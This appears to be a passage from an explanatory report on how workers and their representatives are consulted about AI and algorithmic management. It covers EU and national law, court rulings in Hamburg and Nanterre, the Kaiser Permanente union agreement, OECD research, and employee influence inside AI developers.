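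Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated monitoring or decision-making systems. The representatives can choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. A courier therefore has all four rights except the right to agree or refuse.

These rights depend on national law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into their own law, and Human Rights Watch, in *EU* (2026), was still urging them to do so two days before the deadline. If a country is late, a courier there usually can't rely on the Directive against a private company, though she can still use the GDPR.

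#### The general duty to consult

Outside platform work, the main EU rule on consultation is a 2002 directive that does not mention AI. Each country chooses whether to apply it to companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20. Employers must inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. Introducing software that scores every call and helps set pay would probably qualify, while introducing a tool that summarises calls might not. How much the directive helps workers depends on the national laws that implement it.

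### The proposed Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission plans to extend protection against algorithmic management to ordinary employment through a Quality Jobs Act. *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists five areas: algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, digital and green transitions, and enforcement. The Commission aims to make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from excessive monitoring. Employers' organisations and unions had until 28 September to respond.

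The Commission was due to present the proposal on 15 December 2026. One leaked draft would ban algorithms from dismissing workers, let unions request reviews of faulty systems and provide compensation for harm, according to Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026). *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a proposed ban on using AI to process workers' brain data to assess their cognitive abilities or monitor their mental state. Some versions include safety exceptions, which could allow an employer to check for fatigue but not productivity. National governments would also have to keep algorithmic management proportionate and consult unions and employers' groups in doing so.

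The drafts were undated and differed from each other, so the published text may differ from all of them. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, so workers can't use any of these rights yet. A union's right to request a review would help agents whose scores were already wrong, but it would not by itself give them a say before the employer bought the software.

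Unions and employers disagree about how far the law should go. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), in a statement published by industriAll Europe, says that non-binding measures will not bring the change workers need. BusinessEurope, which represents employers, warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness and undermine their negotiations with unions, according to Pape's briefing for the European Parliament, *Towards a quality jobs act* (2026). Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess risks before introducing a system, suspend it if it does harm, and remain responsible for software they buy. They also want collective bargaining to cover a system's design.

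### Germany: agreement on monitoring

German employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a *works council*, a body with legal rights to be informed and consulted and, on some matters, to agree or refuse. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technical equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any equipment that can monitor employees, whatever the employer intends. Call-scoring software can plainly do so, which means it needs the council's agreement. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides, so the council can delay the software but can't veto it on its own.

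Since 2021, the Act has also treated an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess AI. The council no longer has to prove that it needs one, but it must still agree on the details with the employer, who pays for the expert.

On 16 January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court showed that a works council's right to be asked for its agreement has limits. A medical-technology company had published guidelines allowing staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools at work. They used the tools in a web browser, through private accounts that they set up and paid for themselves. The group works council asked the court for an urgent order to block the tools and withdraw the guidelines, because the company had not obtained its agreement.

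The court refused. It held that the guidelines were instructions on how employees should do their work, which an employer can give without the council's agreement. ChatGPT recorded what employees typed, but the company could not see those records, so it could not use them to monitor anyone. The company could see browser histories, but it already had an agreement with the council about browsers. The council had also failed to show a specific danger to employees' health.

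This was an urgent ruling by a court of first instance, so other courts need not follow it. Its reasoning on monitoring is also fairly narrow, because the main reason for rejecting the council's claim would not have applied if the company had bought its own ChatGPT accounts and could see what each employee asked. With private accounts, however, employees may paste confidential documents into a service that the employer hasn't vetted.

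### France: consultation that a court can enforce

In France, a company with at least 50 employees must consult its elected social and economic committee before introducing new technology. The committee can appoint an expert, and the employer normally pays 80% of the cost and the committee 20%. The committee generally has one month to give an opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. If it gives none by then, the law treats it as having given a negative opinion. The employer does not have to follow the opinion, but cannot introduce the technology until the committee has given it or the deadline has passed.

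The Nanterre court applied this rule on 14 February 2025. A company had told its committee in January 2024 that it planned to introduce several applications that used AI, then began piloting them before the consultation had ended. The company argued that the pilot was only an experiment. The court found that the employees concerned were already using the tools, at least in part, so the pilot was a first stage of the introduction. It ordered the company to suspend the tools until the consultation was over. Courts in Créteil and Paris also ordered suspensions in July and September that year, after employers had gone ahead with AI tools without the required consultation.

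The French committee's right is broader than the German one but weaker. In the Hamburg case, a French committee would have had a better claim to be consulted, because generative AI was a new technology at the company, whether or not it allowed monitoring. But a French committee that objects to call scoring can only delay it by a month or two, while a German works council can insist that scores never affect pay and take the dispute to the conciliation board.

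### When records of AI use become surveillance

The Hamburg court's point about who can read the records matters more now that employers buy AI accounts for their staff. In November 2026 the Austrian trade union federation ÖGB (2026) objected to Smart Reports, a new function from Anthropic. The federation says companies can use Smart Reports to analyse how employees use AI, see which uses the function classes as inefficient or private and, under certain settings, link the results to individuals.

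An employer has legitimate reasons to want some of this information, since it pays for the accounts and may want to know which departments need training. But a chatbot's records reveal much more than a list of opened programs. They can show that an accountant asked three times how a tax rule works, that a salesman drafted a letter to his union, or that a woman looked up her rights during pregnancy. Employees who know that a manager may read a report on their chatbot use will probably ask fewer basic questions, including some whose answers would have prevented a mistake.

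The federation's digital expert, Sebastian Klocker, argued that the danger remains even when companies stress that such systems are not meant for checking on individuals. He described what an employer could do and named none that had done it. The settings matter because a report on a department of 80 people can guide training without exposing anyone, while the same report on a team of three is close to a report on each of them.

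Austrian law already lets works councils veto monitoring that affects human dignity. An employer whose workplace has a works council needs a written agreement with it for any such measure, and no conciliation board can replace the council's consent. The ÖGB's examples include video surveillance, GPS tracking and the recording of performance through work equipment. Whether a report on AI use affects human dignity would depend on how detailed it is and whether it names people. The council can negotiate these settings only if it knows the reporting function exists, and a developer can add such a function to software the employer has used for years.

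### The United States: unions and state law

Most American workers have no elected body that an employer must consult. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires employers to bargain with a union that represents their staff, but only about one worker in ten belongs to a union. The same law forbids employers to dominate or support a labour organisation, which makes it legally risky for a company without a union to set up something like a works council.

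In a unionised call centre, the union can usually demand to bargain over scoring that affects pay or discipline. If talks deadlock, the employer may generally impose its last offer unless the contract forbids it. The union's influence depends on what it has won in its contract and whether its members are willing to strike. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026 by the Economic Policy Institute with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, reports that unions have already negotiated limits on surveillance and protection against losing jobs to AI. It recommends changing federal law to make collective bargaining easier.

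State laws cover workers without a union, but they mostly require employers to inform workers or forbid particular abuses. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and has banned uses that discriminate. In New Jersey, unions are campaigning for a bill called the FAIR Act. According to the campaign's website, FAIR Act NJ, the bill would stop employers from using AI on workers' devices to spy on them outside working hours and would protect workers against discrimination by AI. The campaign promises workers "a voice", but neither of these protections would require employers to ask workers their opinion.

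### Speed, cost, secrecy and the moment of consultation

Employers can object that consultation is slow. Two months is a long time if a competitor already uses the software, and developers may update it several times in that period. This is a good argument against consulting on every small update. It is a weaker argument against consulting before a company first introduces a system that will affect pay for years, since companies often spend longer than two months choosing a supplier.

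An expert who spent ten days assessing call scoring for 200 agents, at €1,200 a day, would cost €12,000, or €60 per agent. Under the French rule, the employer would pay €9,600 and the committee €2,400. That is modest for a large call centre, but a company with 15 employees would pay almost as much for the same assessment. This is a reason to exempt small companies or let several share an expert.

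Confidentiality is a more serious problem because the developer may forbid the employer to reveal how the software works. Employee representatives in Germany and France have a legal duty to keep business secrets, but a developer may not want to rely on it. Representatives can often do without the most sensitive details. To judge call scoring, they mainly need to know what it measures, how scores affect pay and whether some groups score lower. The expert can investigate whether some groups score lower by running sample calls through the software, without seeing its code.

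Unions complain mainly about timing. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers gain no real influence if they hear of a system shortly before installation, and the ÖGB wants works councils involved before the employer buys it. In many of the British call centres that Pannini and Benassi studied, management began consultation only after deciding to adopt the AI. By then an employer has a financial reason to reject even good advice. For example, if it has signed a three-year licence for €300,000 and the representatives persuade it that the software marks people down for their accents, it may lose the whole sum by withdrawing, when it could have followed the same advice at no cost before signing.

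When an employer consults workers' representatives before buying the software, nobody yet knows how it will perform with the company's own agents and customers. A pilot would show this, but after the Nanterre ruling a French employer risks a suspension if staff start using a tool during the consultation. The employer could instead have the software score a few hundred old calls, with names removed and no consequences for anybody, and share the results with the representatives before they give their opinion. The employer would still have to follow data-protection law when reusing the recordings. It would also need the developer to offer a trial before the contract is signed, which large customers can usually get but small ones may have to ask for.

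## Agreeing with workers on AI before it is introduced

Employers and workers' representatives can agree on how to make decisions about AI before choosing a tool. Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions did this in 2025. Kaiser is an American non-profit that provides health insurance and runs hospitals and clinics. The Alliance represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees, including nurses, technicians and service staff. American employers don't generally have to bargain over which technology they buy, so the two sides went further than the law required.

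*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how the parties reached the agreement. The account is unusually detailed because the three researchers sat in on the talks, but one of them also helped shape the agreement.

### A year of preparation

Kaiser and its unions have had a formal partnership since 1997, when strikes and strong competition had brought their relations to a crisis. Two of its products made the AI talks easier. One is an existing agreement that protects workers against layoffs when Kaiser restructures or changes its technology, so the negotiators did not need to spend much time on job losses. The other is a network of more than 3,500 *unit-based teams*, in which workers, managers and often doctors from one department meet regularly to improve care and the way they work.

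The Alliance began preparing in early 2024. That autumn Thomas Kochan, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), showed its leaders a framework that gives workers a say in four phases: defining the problem, designing the tool and the work around it, training staff, and supporting people whose jobs change. In December he presented it to a joint committee of Kaiser managers and union leaders. In February 2025, about 300 Alliance leaders and 80 Kaiser leaders held a joint conference, which is rare because each side usually prepares for bargaining in private. In the workshops, some participants feared that AI would take their jobs, while others already used it at work.

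Kochan also suggested that the two sides set up a separate group for AI and use a particular bargaining method, and they did both. The researchers agreed to observe and not advise from then on, except that both sides asked Kochan to repeat his presentation to the new group. Kaiser and the Alliance could comment on the report before publication, and the researchers attended some of the unions' private meetings but none of management's. The researchers disclose all of this. These ties give little reason to doubt their description of events, but their praise for the approach is partly praise for advice they gave themselves.

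### Interest-based bargaining

In ordinary bargaining, each side states a position, such as a raise of 25% or 15%, and they settle somewhere in between. In *interest-based bargaining*, both sides first explain why they want something, then look for solutions that meet both sides' needs. Facilitators at Kaiser illustrated the difference with an orange that two parties want. If the parties argue only about who gets it, they will probably cut it in half. In the classic version of the example, one wants the juice and the other wants the peel for a cake, so both can have everything they need.

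The AI group had seventeen union and seventeen management representatives, with two facilitators. It met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days each time, and talked for more than 150 hours in total. If all 34 representatives attended throughout, they spent at least 5,100 hours, or nearly three years of work for one full-time employee. At an illustrative $60 an hour, that time would have cost about $306,000, or $5 for each worker the Alliance represents.

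The group spent some of this time learning. A Kaiser executive explained the main types of AI, a psychologist discussed how it can reduce people's autonomy and motivation, and a surgeon described how Kaiser had introduced surgical robots. Members also read about Duke Health, a hospital system where staff resisted AI tools that gave them extra work for little benefit. Some used ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, without entering confidential information, to sort the two sides' interests into categories, and then argued about the results.

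Managers spoke most often about speed, because they feared that a slow process would harm patients and leave Kaiser behind its competitors. Union members replied that leaving workers out also caused delays, and described tools that Kaiser had bought before asking the people who would use them. Stated as positions, these concerns would have been "no more committees" and "a worker on every committee". But the two sides' interests overlapped, because neither wanted to buy a tool and then have to redesign it.

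The method works poorly when people don't admit their interests. Some managers saw little value in Kaiser's existing joint committees and didn't want another, but they told the researchers this only in private. Some union members suspected it and were frustrated that nobody would say it openly. Few of the managers in the group chose or bought technology themselves, so union members wondered who did. Even managers who are honest about their own interests may be unable to promise much if they can't speak for the people who buy software.

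### The dispute over "inception"

Unions and managers both wanted workers involved early, but they disagreed about how early. For the unions, involvement at "inception" meant helping to define the problem and compare possible solutions. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was after a tool had been chosen, when planning for its introduction began.

Workers can influence more when they are consulted early. Suppose nurses on one ward spend two hours of every shift on paperwork. If Kaiser consults them at the beginning, they may say that half of the forms duplicate each other and that the hospital could abolish them without any AI. If it consults them after choosing a note-taking tool, they can comment on training and templates, but the purpose, supplier and price are already fixed.

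Managers were cautious for several reasons. Purchasing involves confidential prices, some products take specialist knowledge to assess, and busy union representatives might not have time for every proposal. Different parts of Kaiser also buy their own technology, so head office may not know that a project has begun. One manager warned that a contractual promise of involvement at "inception" would lead to many *grievances* (formal complaints that an employer has broken the contract) because nobody could say exactly when an idea started.

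He was right that the word is hard to define, but the parties could have tied the duty to an event everyone can recognise. For example, a contract could require Kaiser to consult before it asks suppliers for bids, starts a pilot or signs a purchase agreement. The works council at a German telecoms company obtained similar terms, which require management to consult it before buying new technology and to outline the digital changes planned for the next two years.

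Under the Kaiser agreement, workers' input will be part of the AI life cycle, which "may include" identifying the problem and designing the solution. The agreement does not use the word "inception", and its wording allows the involvement the unions wanted without guaranteeing it for any particular tool.

The two sides also argued about the word "override". Managers thought people already had enough authority over the software, because doctors, nurses and other licensed staff are legally responsible for their decisions. But the unions also represent workers without a licence, who may have equally good reasons to disagree with a recommendation. For instance, a receptionist may notice that a caller the software ranks as non-urgent can barely finish a sentence. The final text requires AI to complement professional judgement and practice, with "the ability to intervene, as appropriate". This may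 allow the receptionist to intervene, but the clause doesn't specify who decides when intervention is appropriate.

### What is binding and what is advisory

Under the two main parts of the agreement, a national task force of five union and five management members will discuss technology that affects at least two of Kaiser's regions, and the unit-based teams will propose uses for AI. The contract text, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), makes some of these terms more binding than others.

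| Subject | What the parties agreed | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI that monitors productivity or performance | Kaiser will inform the union of any new system, following local practice | Binding, but workers can enforce it only through their local contracts |
| Creating the task force | Within 120 days of ratification | A duty with a deadline |
| The task force's conclusions | Recommendations on development, introduction, training and communication | Advisory |
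| Unit-based teams | Training in innovation, and a better record of their ideas | A duty to support the teams, but none to adopt an idea |
| Workers' input | Included in the AI life cycle through the task force and teams | Worded as a duty, without a required stage or amount |
| Bias, transparency and accountability | AI must reflect "partnership values" | A statement of principle |

The only specific duty about a tool is to inform, which is the lowest of the four levels of participation. This duty covers the software workers are most likely to fear, but it doesn't give them a right to refuse it. Unions can still use any local bargaining rights they have, because discussion in the task force doesn't replace those rights.

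Although the two sides have equal numbers on the task force, Kaiser could apparently still buy a tool that all ten members recommended against. In practice a unanimous recommendation would be hard to ignore, especially if the management members are the executives who approve such purchases. Kochan and colleagues therefore urge Kaiser to appoint those executives and not only specialists in labour relations. The contract states an intention to include senior leaders and executives with experience of technology, but it doesn't require the person who controls the budget to attend.

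The task force can also discuss AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline. It doesn't normally cover systems used in only one region, though its members may agree to review a large one. Half the members represent management, so the unions probably can't force such a review.

### Ideas from 3,500 teams

The unit-based teams could influence AI earlier than the task force, because they start from problems in their own departments. A pharmacy team might report that patients keep ringing to ask whether their medicine is ready, and suggest automatic messages. Under the agreement, Kaiser's database of team projects should also record ideas that have not yet become projects, so that a pharmacy in Oregon can see what one in Georgia has proposed.

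If each team submitted one idea a year and a reader spent half an hour on each, reading them would take 1,750 hours, roughly a full-time job. A task force of ten senior people can't do that. The negotiators considered giving the job to the partnership's regional councils, but thought the councils were overloaded and varied too much from place to place. The contract makes the councils responsible for assigning some tasks, such as reviewing and reporting the teams' ideas, but it doesn't specify how a good idea reaches the task force or a software buyer.

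Kochan and colleagues recommend training the teams' coaches in AI and assigning some IT staff to look for tools that could address complaints from the wards. They also suggest "peer advisers", union members who learn a tool and then help their colleagues. Kaiser used such advisers when it introduced electronic medical records, and workers trusted them. Peer advisers can also report faults, since colleagues may tell them about mistakes they wouldn't admit to a manager.

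Even a well-run system would leave out most of Kaiser's workforce, because the Alliance covers only about a quarter of employees. Many AI tools will also affect members of the other large union group at Kaiser, the Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, but the negotiators did not decide how to involve that group.

### The strikes, and what became of the agreement

The AI group finished its work in August 2025, but the talks on pay went badly. The Alliance unions held a five-day strike in October. In early 2026, a union of nurses and other clinicians in southern California and Hawaii went on strike for four weeks according to the researchers, or five according to Kaiser. Kaiser also ended national bargaining and moved the unresolved issues to separate talks with local unions.

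Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) announced on 16 April that workers had ratified 52 contracts covering more than 61,000 employees. Their basic pay will rise by 21.5% over the life of the contracts, the figure Kaiser first offered in October. The parties attached the AI agreement to each local contract.

Kochan and colleagues take the survival of the AI agreement as a sign that both sides were committed to it. That is plausible, since either could have used it as a bargaining chip. The agreement may also have survived because it required little of Kaiser, which had promised information, discussion and training but kept the final decision on nearly every tool. Kaiser would therefore have gained little by withdrawing.

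The dispute damaged the partnership that the AI agreement depends on. The task force, the regional councils and the unit-based teams need managers and union members willing to meet and speak frankly. In March the two sides agreed to hold talks within 90 days of ratification on how to "reconstitute" their partnership. The dispute also delayed the practical work. The regional councils were supposed to assign their tasks by 1 April, two weeks before Kaiser announced that workers had ratified the contracts.

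### A list of AI tools that may not exist

Union negotiators repeatedly asked for a full inventory of the AI Kaiser already used, and managers kept answering that it might not be feasible. Different regions and departments buy their own products, and suppliers add AI to software Kaiser has used for years. The researchers suspect managers also gave this answer because the group included few IT professionals.

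The unions' request for a complete list was important, though the managers may well have been right that it was impossible. Workers can't comment on a tool they don't know about, and the task force can't discuss prospective purchases if nobody reports them. Management will also have trouble promising that its systems are fair if it doesn't know which ones it has.

Kaiser could reasonably start with a partial list, covering software that monitors staff, helps decide who gets hired or disciplined, or recommends treatment. It could then require every department to register new AI before signing a contract. The list would miss older products at first, but each renewal would add some.

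### No results yet

Kochan and colleagues studied how Kaiser and the unions reached an agreement. They offer no data on whether it has changed a purchase, prevented an error or improved anybody's job. It was too early to expect any when they published the study in July 2026, because the parties had yet to launch the task force. If the 120 days began with Kaiser's announcement in April, the deadline was 14 August, but it is unclear from public documents whether the parties met it.

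Meanwhile, nurses in Kaiser's call centres complain in The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) that monitoring tools and AI put speed and savings before quality and safety. Romeo's *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (2026), which is partly about Kaiser, reports complaints about software that helps decide who needs care and how urgently. These complaints suggest what a successful agreement would have to change, but they can't show that this one has failed, because the workers may belong to unions outside the Alliance and the tools may be older than the agreement.

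*The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026) gives a more favourable account, describing workers influencing investments in AI and the design of tools at Kaiser, the hospital company HCA and the Mayo Clinic. Workers can therefore have influence in hospitals with quite different labour relations. To judge how much the Kaiser agreement adds, we would need to compare similar tools introduced with and without the new procedures, and check how often staff comments led Kaiser to change or reject a tool.

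Other American unions have concentrated on limits on AI rather than procedures. Screenwriters and actors won rules on AI from the film and television studios in 2023, after two long strikes, and the hospitality union UNITE HERE has company-wide agreements with large hotel and casino operators. Kochan and colleagues acknowledge that the Kaiser agreement gives less attention to such limits, perhaps because local contracts cover them. Limits give workers something definite to enforce, though procedures can adapt to future tools. Pennsylvania and the public-service union SEIU chose a third approach, a pilot followed by an evaluation of how state employees might use AI.

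### The OECD's experiment in three German firms

An experiment can test whether talking to workers leads to a better design, which the Kaiser case can't. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports one run for the OECD with workers, managers and works council representatives at three German manufacturing firms. Participants dealt with a simulated algorithmic management system whose design affected both the firm's productivity and the quality of workers' jobs. According to НРАТ's *ОЕСР* (2025), a Ukrainian summary of the paper, a computer simulation showed them different design features, and they then discussed as a group which set of features they could all accept.

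The consultations could end in agreement on a "win-win" design that, in the participants' judgement, kept the productivity gains and improved the workers' jobs.

A simplified example, with invented figures, shows how that can happen.

| Design | Gain in output | Change in job quality (−5 to +5) |
|---|---|---|
| Software sets the order and pace of tasks | 10% | −3 |
| Software sets the order, workers set the pace | 9% | +1 |
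| Workers set both | 2% | +3 |

A manager who considers only output will choose the first design, while workers who consider only their jobs will choose the third. After a discussion, both may settle on the second, because the firm gives up one percentage point of output and the workers avoid a system they would hate. The manager might never have considered the second design without hearing that workers were bothered by the pace and not the order.

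But if the second design raised output by only 4%, the firm would have to give up more than half of its gain to choose it. The manager might understand the workers' objection perfectly and still choose the first design. Consultation helps most when a firm doesn't know what its workers object to, or when a change that matters to them costs the firm little. When both sides understand each other but want different things, workers need bargaining power or a legal right.

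The evidence on productivity is also weaker than "win-win" suggests. The participants judged a simulated system, which is weaker evidence than a year of measuring output and workers' stress in a factory that uses a real one. People may also accept a compromise more easily when nobody's bonus depends on it. With only three firms, one unusually good relationship between a manager and a works council could affect the overall result. All three were manufacturers in Germany, where works councils have a say over monitoring technology, so the result may not apply to an American shop or an Italian hotel. Milanez recommends further studies with more participants, industries and countries.

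### How many employers say they consult

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. It found algorithmic management at 90% of firms in the United States, an average of 79% in the four European countries, and 40% in Japan. The American and European figures are far higher than the 42% for small and medium-sized European companies in the Eurobarometer survey, partly because the OECD's definition includes software that only draws up work schedules or records working hours, with or without AI.

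Nearly two-thirds of the managers whose firms used such tools had at least one concern about them. The most common was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%), while 27% couldn't follow the software's reasoning and 27% thought it didn't adequately protect workers' health. Managers are often subject to these systems too, and may have to defend a decision they don't understand.

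Sixty-three percent of firms said they consulted workers or their representatives, but they mainly consulted managers, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD. TUAC argues for workers' interests, but its objection is strong. A department head who comments on new scheduling software is an employee and may well improve it, but she won't have to work the shifts it assigns, such as one that ends at two in the morning followed by another that starts at ten.

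The respondents were also managers, so the survey records what employers believe they do. Workers at the same firms would probably report less consultation, because some would not remember being consulted or would not count a briefing as consultation. A headline figure also can't show whether firms consulted workers before buying the AI or changed anything as a result. The OECD says more research is needed to find out which of these measures work.

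### Does influence improve people's jobs?

Earlier surveys in the OECD's *AI and work* found that workers had better experiences with AI where employers trained and consulted them. TUAC cites evidence from the Nordic countries that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have influence over it. Both findings fit the idea that consultation helps, but they also fit the simpler explanation that considerate employers consult their staff, choose better software and treat people well in other ways.

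Studies of new legal rights avoid part of this problem, because firms don't choose whether the law covers them. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) examined a 1991 law that gave workers in Finnish firms with at least 150 employees a right to seats on boards or advisory councils. It compared changes in these firms with changes in other firms over the same period. Productivity rose slightly, and a few more firms survived. Workers were no less likely to leave, and other measures of job quality improved a little at most. A 2008 law on shop-floor representation had similarly limited effects.

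These results should reassure employers who fear that a worker on the board will ruin the company, but they are less encouraging for anyone who expects representation alone to transform people's jobs. The Finnish law mainly aimed to improve communication between workers and management, so it is a reasonable comparison for Kaiser's task force but a poor one for a works council that can refuse its agreement.

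The evidence on job security in Germany is more favourable. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, linked workers' employment records to data on where companies had installed industrial robots. When a plant automated, its existing workers were less likely to lose their jobs if it had a works council. The University of Bonn (2025) reports that when blue-collar workers gained works council seats, through elections or retirements, job security rose while wages stayed stable. A company where only office staff represent the workforce may therefore get different results.

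Legal rights are also less useful to people who don't understand the technology. A policy brief from the INCODING research project describes algorithmic management at a German industrial company and a delivery service. In both, the works council lacked the ability to analyse the systems and influence their design. At the delivery service, the council claimed that managers informally used the data to discipline people, which management strongly denied. A council with access to the system's records and someone who could interpret them might have settled the question.

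*Collaboration workplace practice adoption and performance* (2026) reports the largest experiment on cooperation between managers and workers, which was about safety rather than AI. In a field experiment with 12,761 small and medium-sized firms, researchers encouraged owners, managers and workers to collaborate on safety. This led to more safety training and to fewer and less severe accidents. The experiment is much better evidence of cause and effect than a survey, and accidents are a firmer measure than opinions. But nearly everyone in a firm wants fewer accidents, while interests diverge more over software that sets the pace of work, so cooperation on AI may produce smaller benefits or be harder to achieve.

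Judging by these studies, involving workers probably does firms little harm and sometimes helps them. The evidence that it improves jobs is weaker, and none of the studies measures the long-term effects of an AI agreement like Kaiser's.

### What an employer without a union could copy

Kochan and colleagues believe that employers without a union can adapt Kaiser's approach, though they doubt that workers' input will have much influence without collective representation. The following steps draw on Kaiser's approach and try to add some of what it left out.

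1. Put the person who approves software purchases in the room. At Kaiser too few such people took part, and a manager without a budget can only pass messages on.
2. List the AI already in use, starting with anything that monitors, scores or schedules staff.
3. Let employees elect their own representatives by secret ballot, with seats for each main type of job and shift. Managers shouldn't vote or stand.
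4. Give the representatives paid time and independent training before the first decision. Kaiser's negotiators heard from two academics and an official of a teachers' union as well as from two of Kaiser's own doctors.
5. Ask each department for its worst problems before any supplier gives a demonstration, and include solutions that need no software.
6. Name the event that triggers consultation, such as the request for bids, so nobody has to argue about when a project began.
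7. Reply to each recommendation in writing, and record the ideas and replies where all staff can read them.

For a company with 500 employees, agreeing with workers on AI need not be expensive. Eight representatives who each spent 40 hours a year on it, at $40 an hour including replacement staff, would cost $12,800. An outside adviser for five days at $1,200 a day would add $6,000, for a total of $18,800, or less than $38 per employee. American employers should take legal advice first, because US law bans employer-dominated labour organisations.

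Before asking workers for ideas, the employer should promise that nobody will lose their job because of a suggestion they or their colleagues make. An accounts clerk who knows how to automate half of her work has no reason to mention it if she would be made redundant as a result. A promise in a staff newsletter is much easier to break than a negotiated agreement like the one Kaiser's workers had, which the company couldn't cancel whenever business was bad.

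Such a company would also lack a representative whom employees trust and management can't remove. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* (2026) reports as a finding that workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them. In the full report, this is only a claim that union representatives made during the talks and that managers seemed to accept. Nobody tested it on the workers. It is still plausible, partly because a union representative can also say that a tool is bad. Staff have less reason to believe reassurance from a colleague whose manager writes her appraisal.

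Unions and elected committees differ most in what they can do when management says no. Kaiser's unions can file a grievance if the company introduces monitoring software without telling them, and they can strike when a contract expires. An elected committee without a union can complain, resign or talk to a journalist. An employer could give the committee some power by letting it postpone a new system for thirty days, or by agreeing in advance to accept an outside mediator's decision on a few named questions, such as whether scores may affect pay. But the employer can take these powers back at the first serious disagreement unless it also puts them in a contract that employees can enforce.

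## How employees of AI companies influence decisions

Employees of an AI company know how its software performed in tests, which a user such as a nurse at Kaiser may never learn. They see models before release, including some that the company never releases, and they know which tests a model failed and whether anyone fixed the cause. They are also hard to replace, because few people can train or test the largest models and competitors are eager to hire them. A company that ignores its researchers may therefore lose the team that builds its next model, a much greater loss than the subscription it may lose by ignoring one user's complaint.

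Employees also depend on the company more than most users do. Many own shares in it or expect to, so a delayed launch can cost them money. Most American employees work *at will*, meaning their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI staff who lost their jobs could also lose large future payouts.

### Comments, launch reviews and vetoes

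Commenting on the company's rules is the weakest way for employees to influence a decision. At OpenAI, any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, but a group from several departments approves the final text, so employees who propose changes are consulted but don't make the final decision. OpenAI reports that dozens of people have written parts of the Spec, and that staff can often reach real consensus, especially when they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to see where they disagree. The Spec covers only how a model should behave, so commenting on it can't delay a launch.

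Launch reviews give staff more influence. Before a release, people from research, security, legal and other departments examine the test results and advise whether to go ahead. But the losses from a delay are obvious, while the harm a reviewer fears is uncertain. The testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update in April 2025 could advise against it but not stop it. Such doubts would be harder to overlook if every reviewer had to state in writing whether the model was ready.

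A safety team has decision authority if it can block a release, but developers usually leave the final decision to someone more senior. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its rules for models with dangerous abilities, describes a Safety Advisory Group that assesses risks and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then decides. A board committee can delay a release, but its members depend on staff to tell them about problems.

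Management can also dissolve a safety team, which ends any veto the team held. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, after the team's two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products.

An employee who raises a concern with colleagues and gets no answer can report it confidentially without going through her manager. Whether she dares to depends on how well the company and the law protect her.

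### Open letters and resignations

#### Project Maven, 2018

In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage in a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking management to end the work, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies. Google's management also remained free to change its policy, and in February 2025 the company dropped its pledge on weapons.

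#### The return of Sam Altman, 2023

Staff letters can influence decisions that have little to do with a particular AI system. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

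The letter in which OpenAI employees threatened to quit worked because nearly all of them signed it and had jobs available elsewhere. Many also had a financial reason to sign, since they would soon have a chance to sell shares at a high price. The letter weakened a board whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, so employee power does not always make a company more cautious.

#### The "right to warn", 2024

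*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them. Whistleblower laws did not help because they protected people who reported illegal acts, while many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went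 public after other routes had failed.

OpenAI gave up its ban on criticism before the letter appeared. In October 2024 it became the first leading AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, and California passed a law on the subject in 2025. The letter may have contributed to both, but so may press coverage and campaigners asking for the same things.

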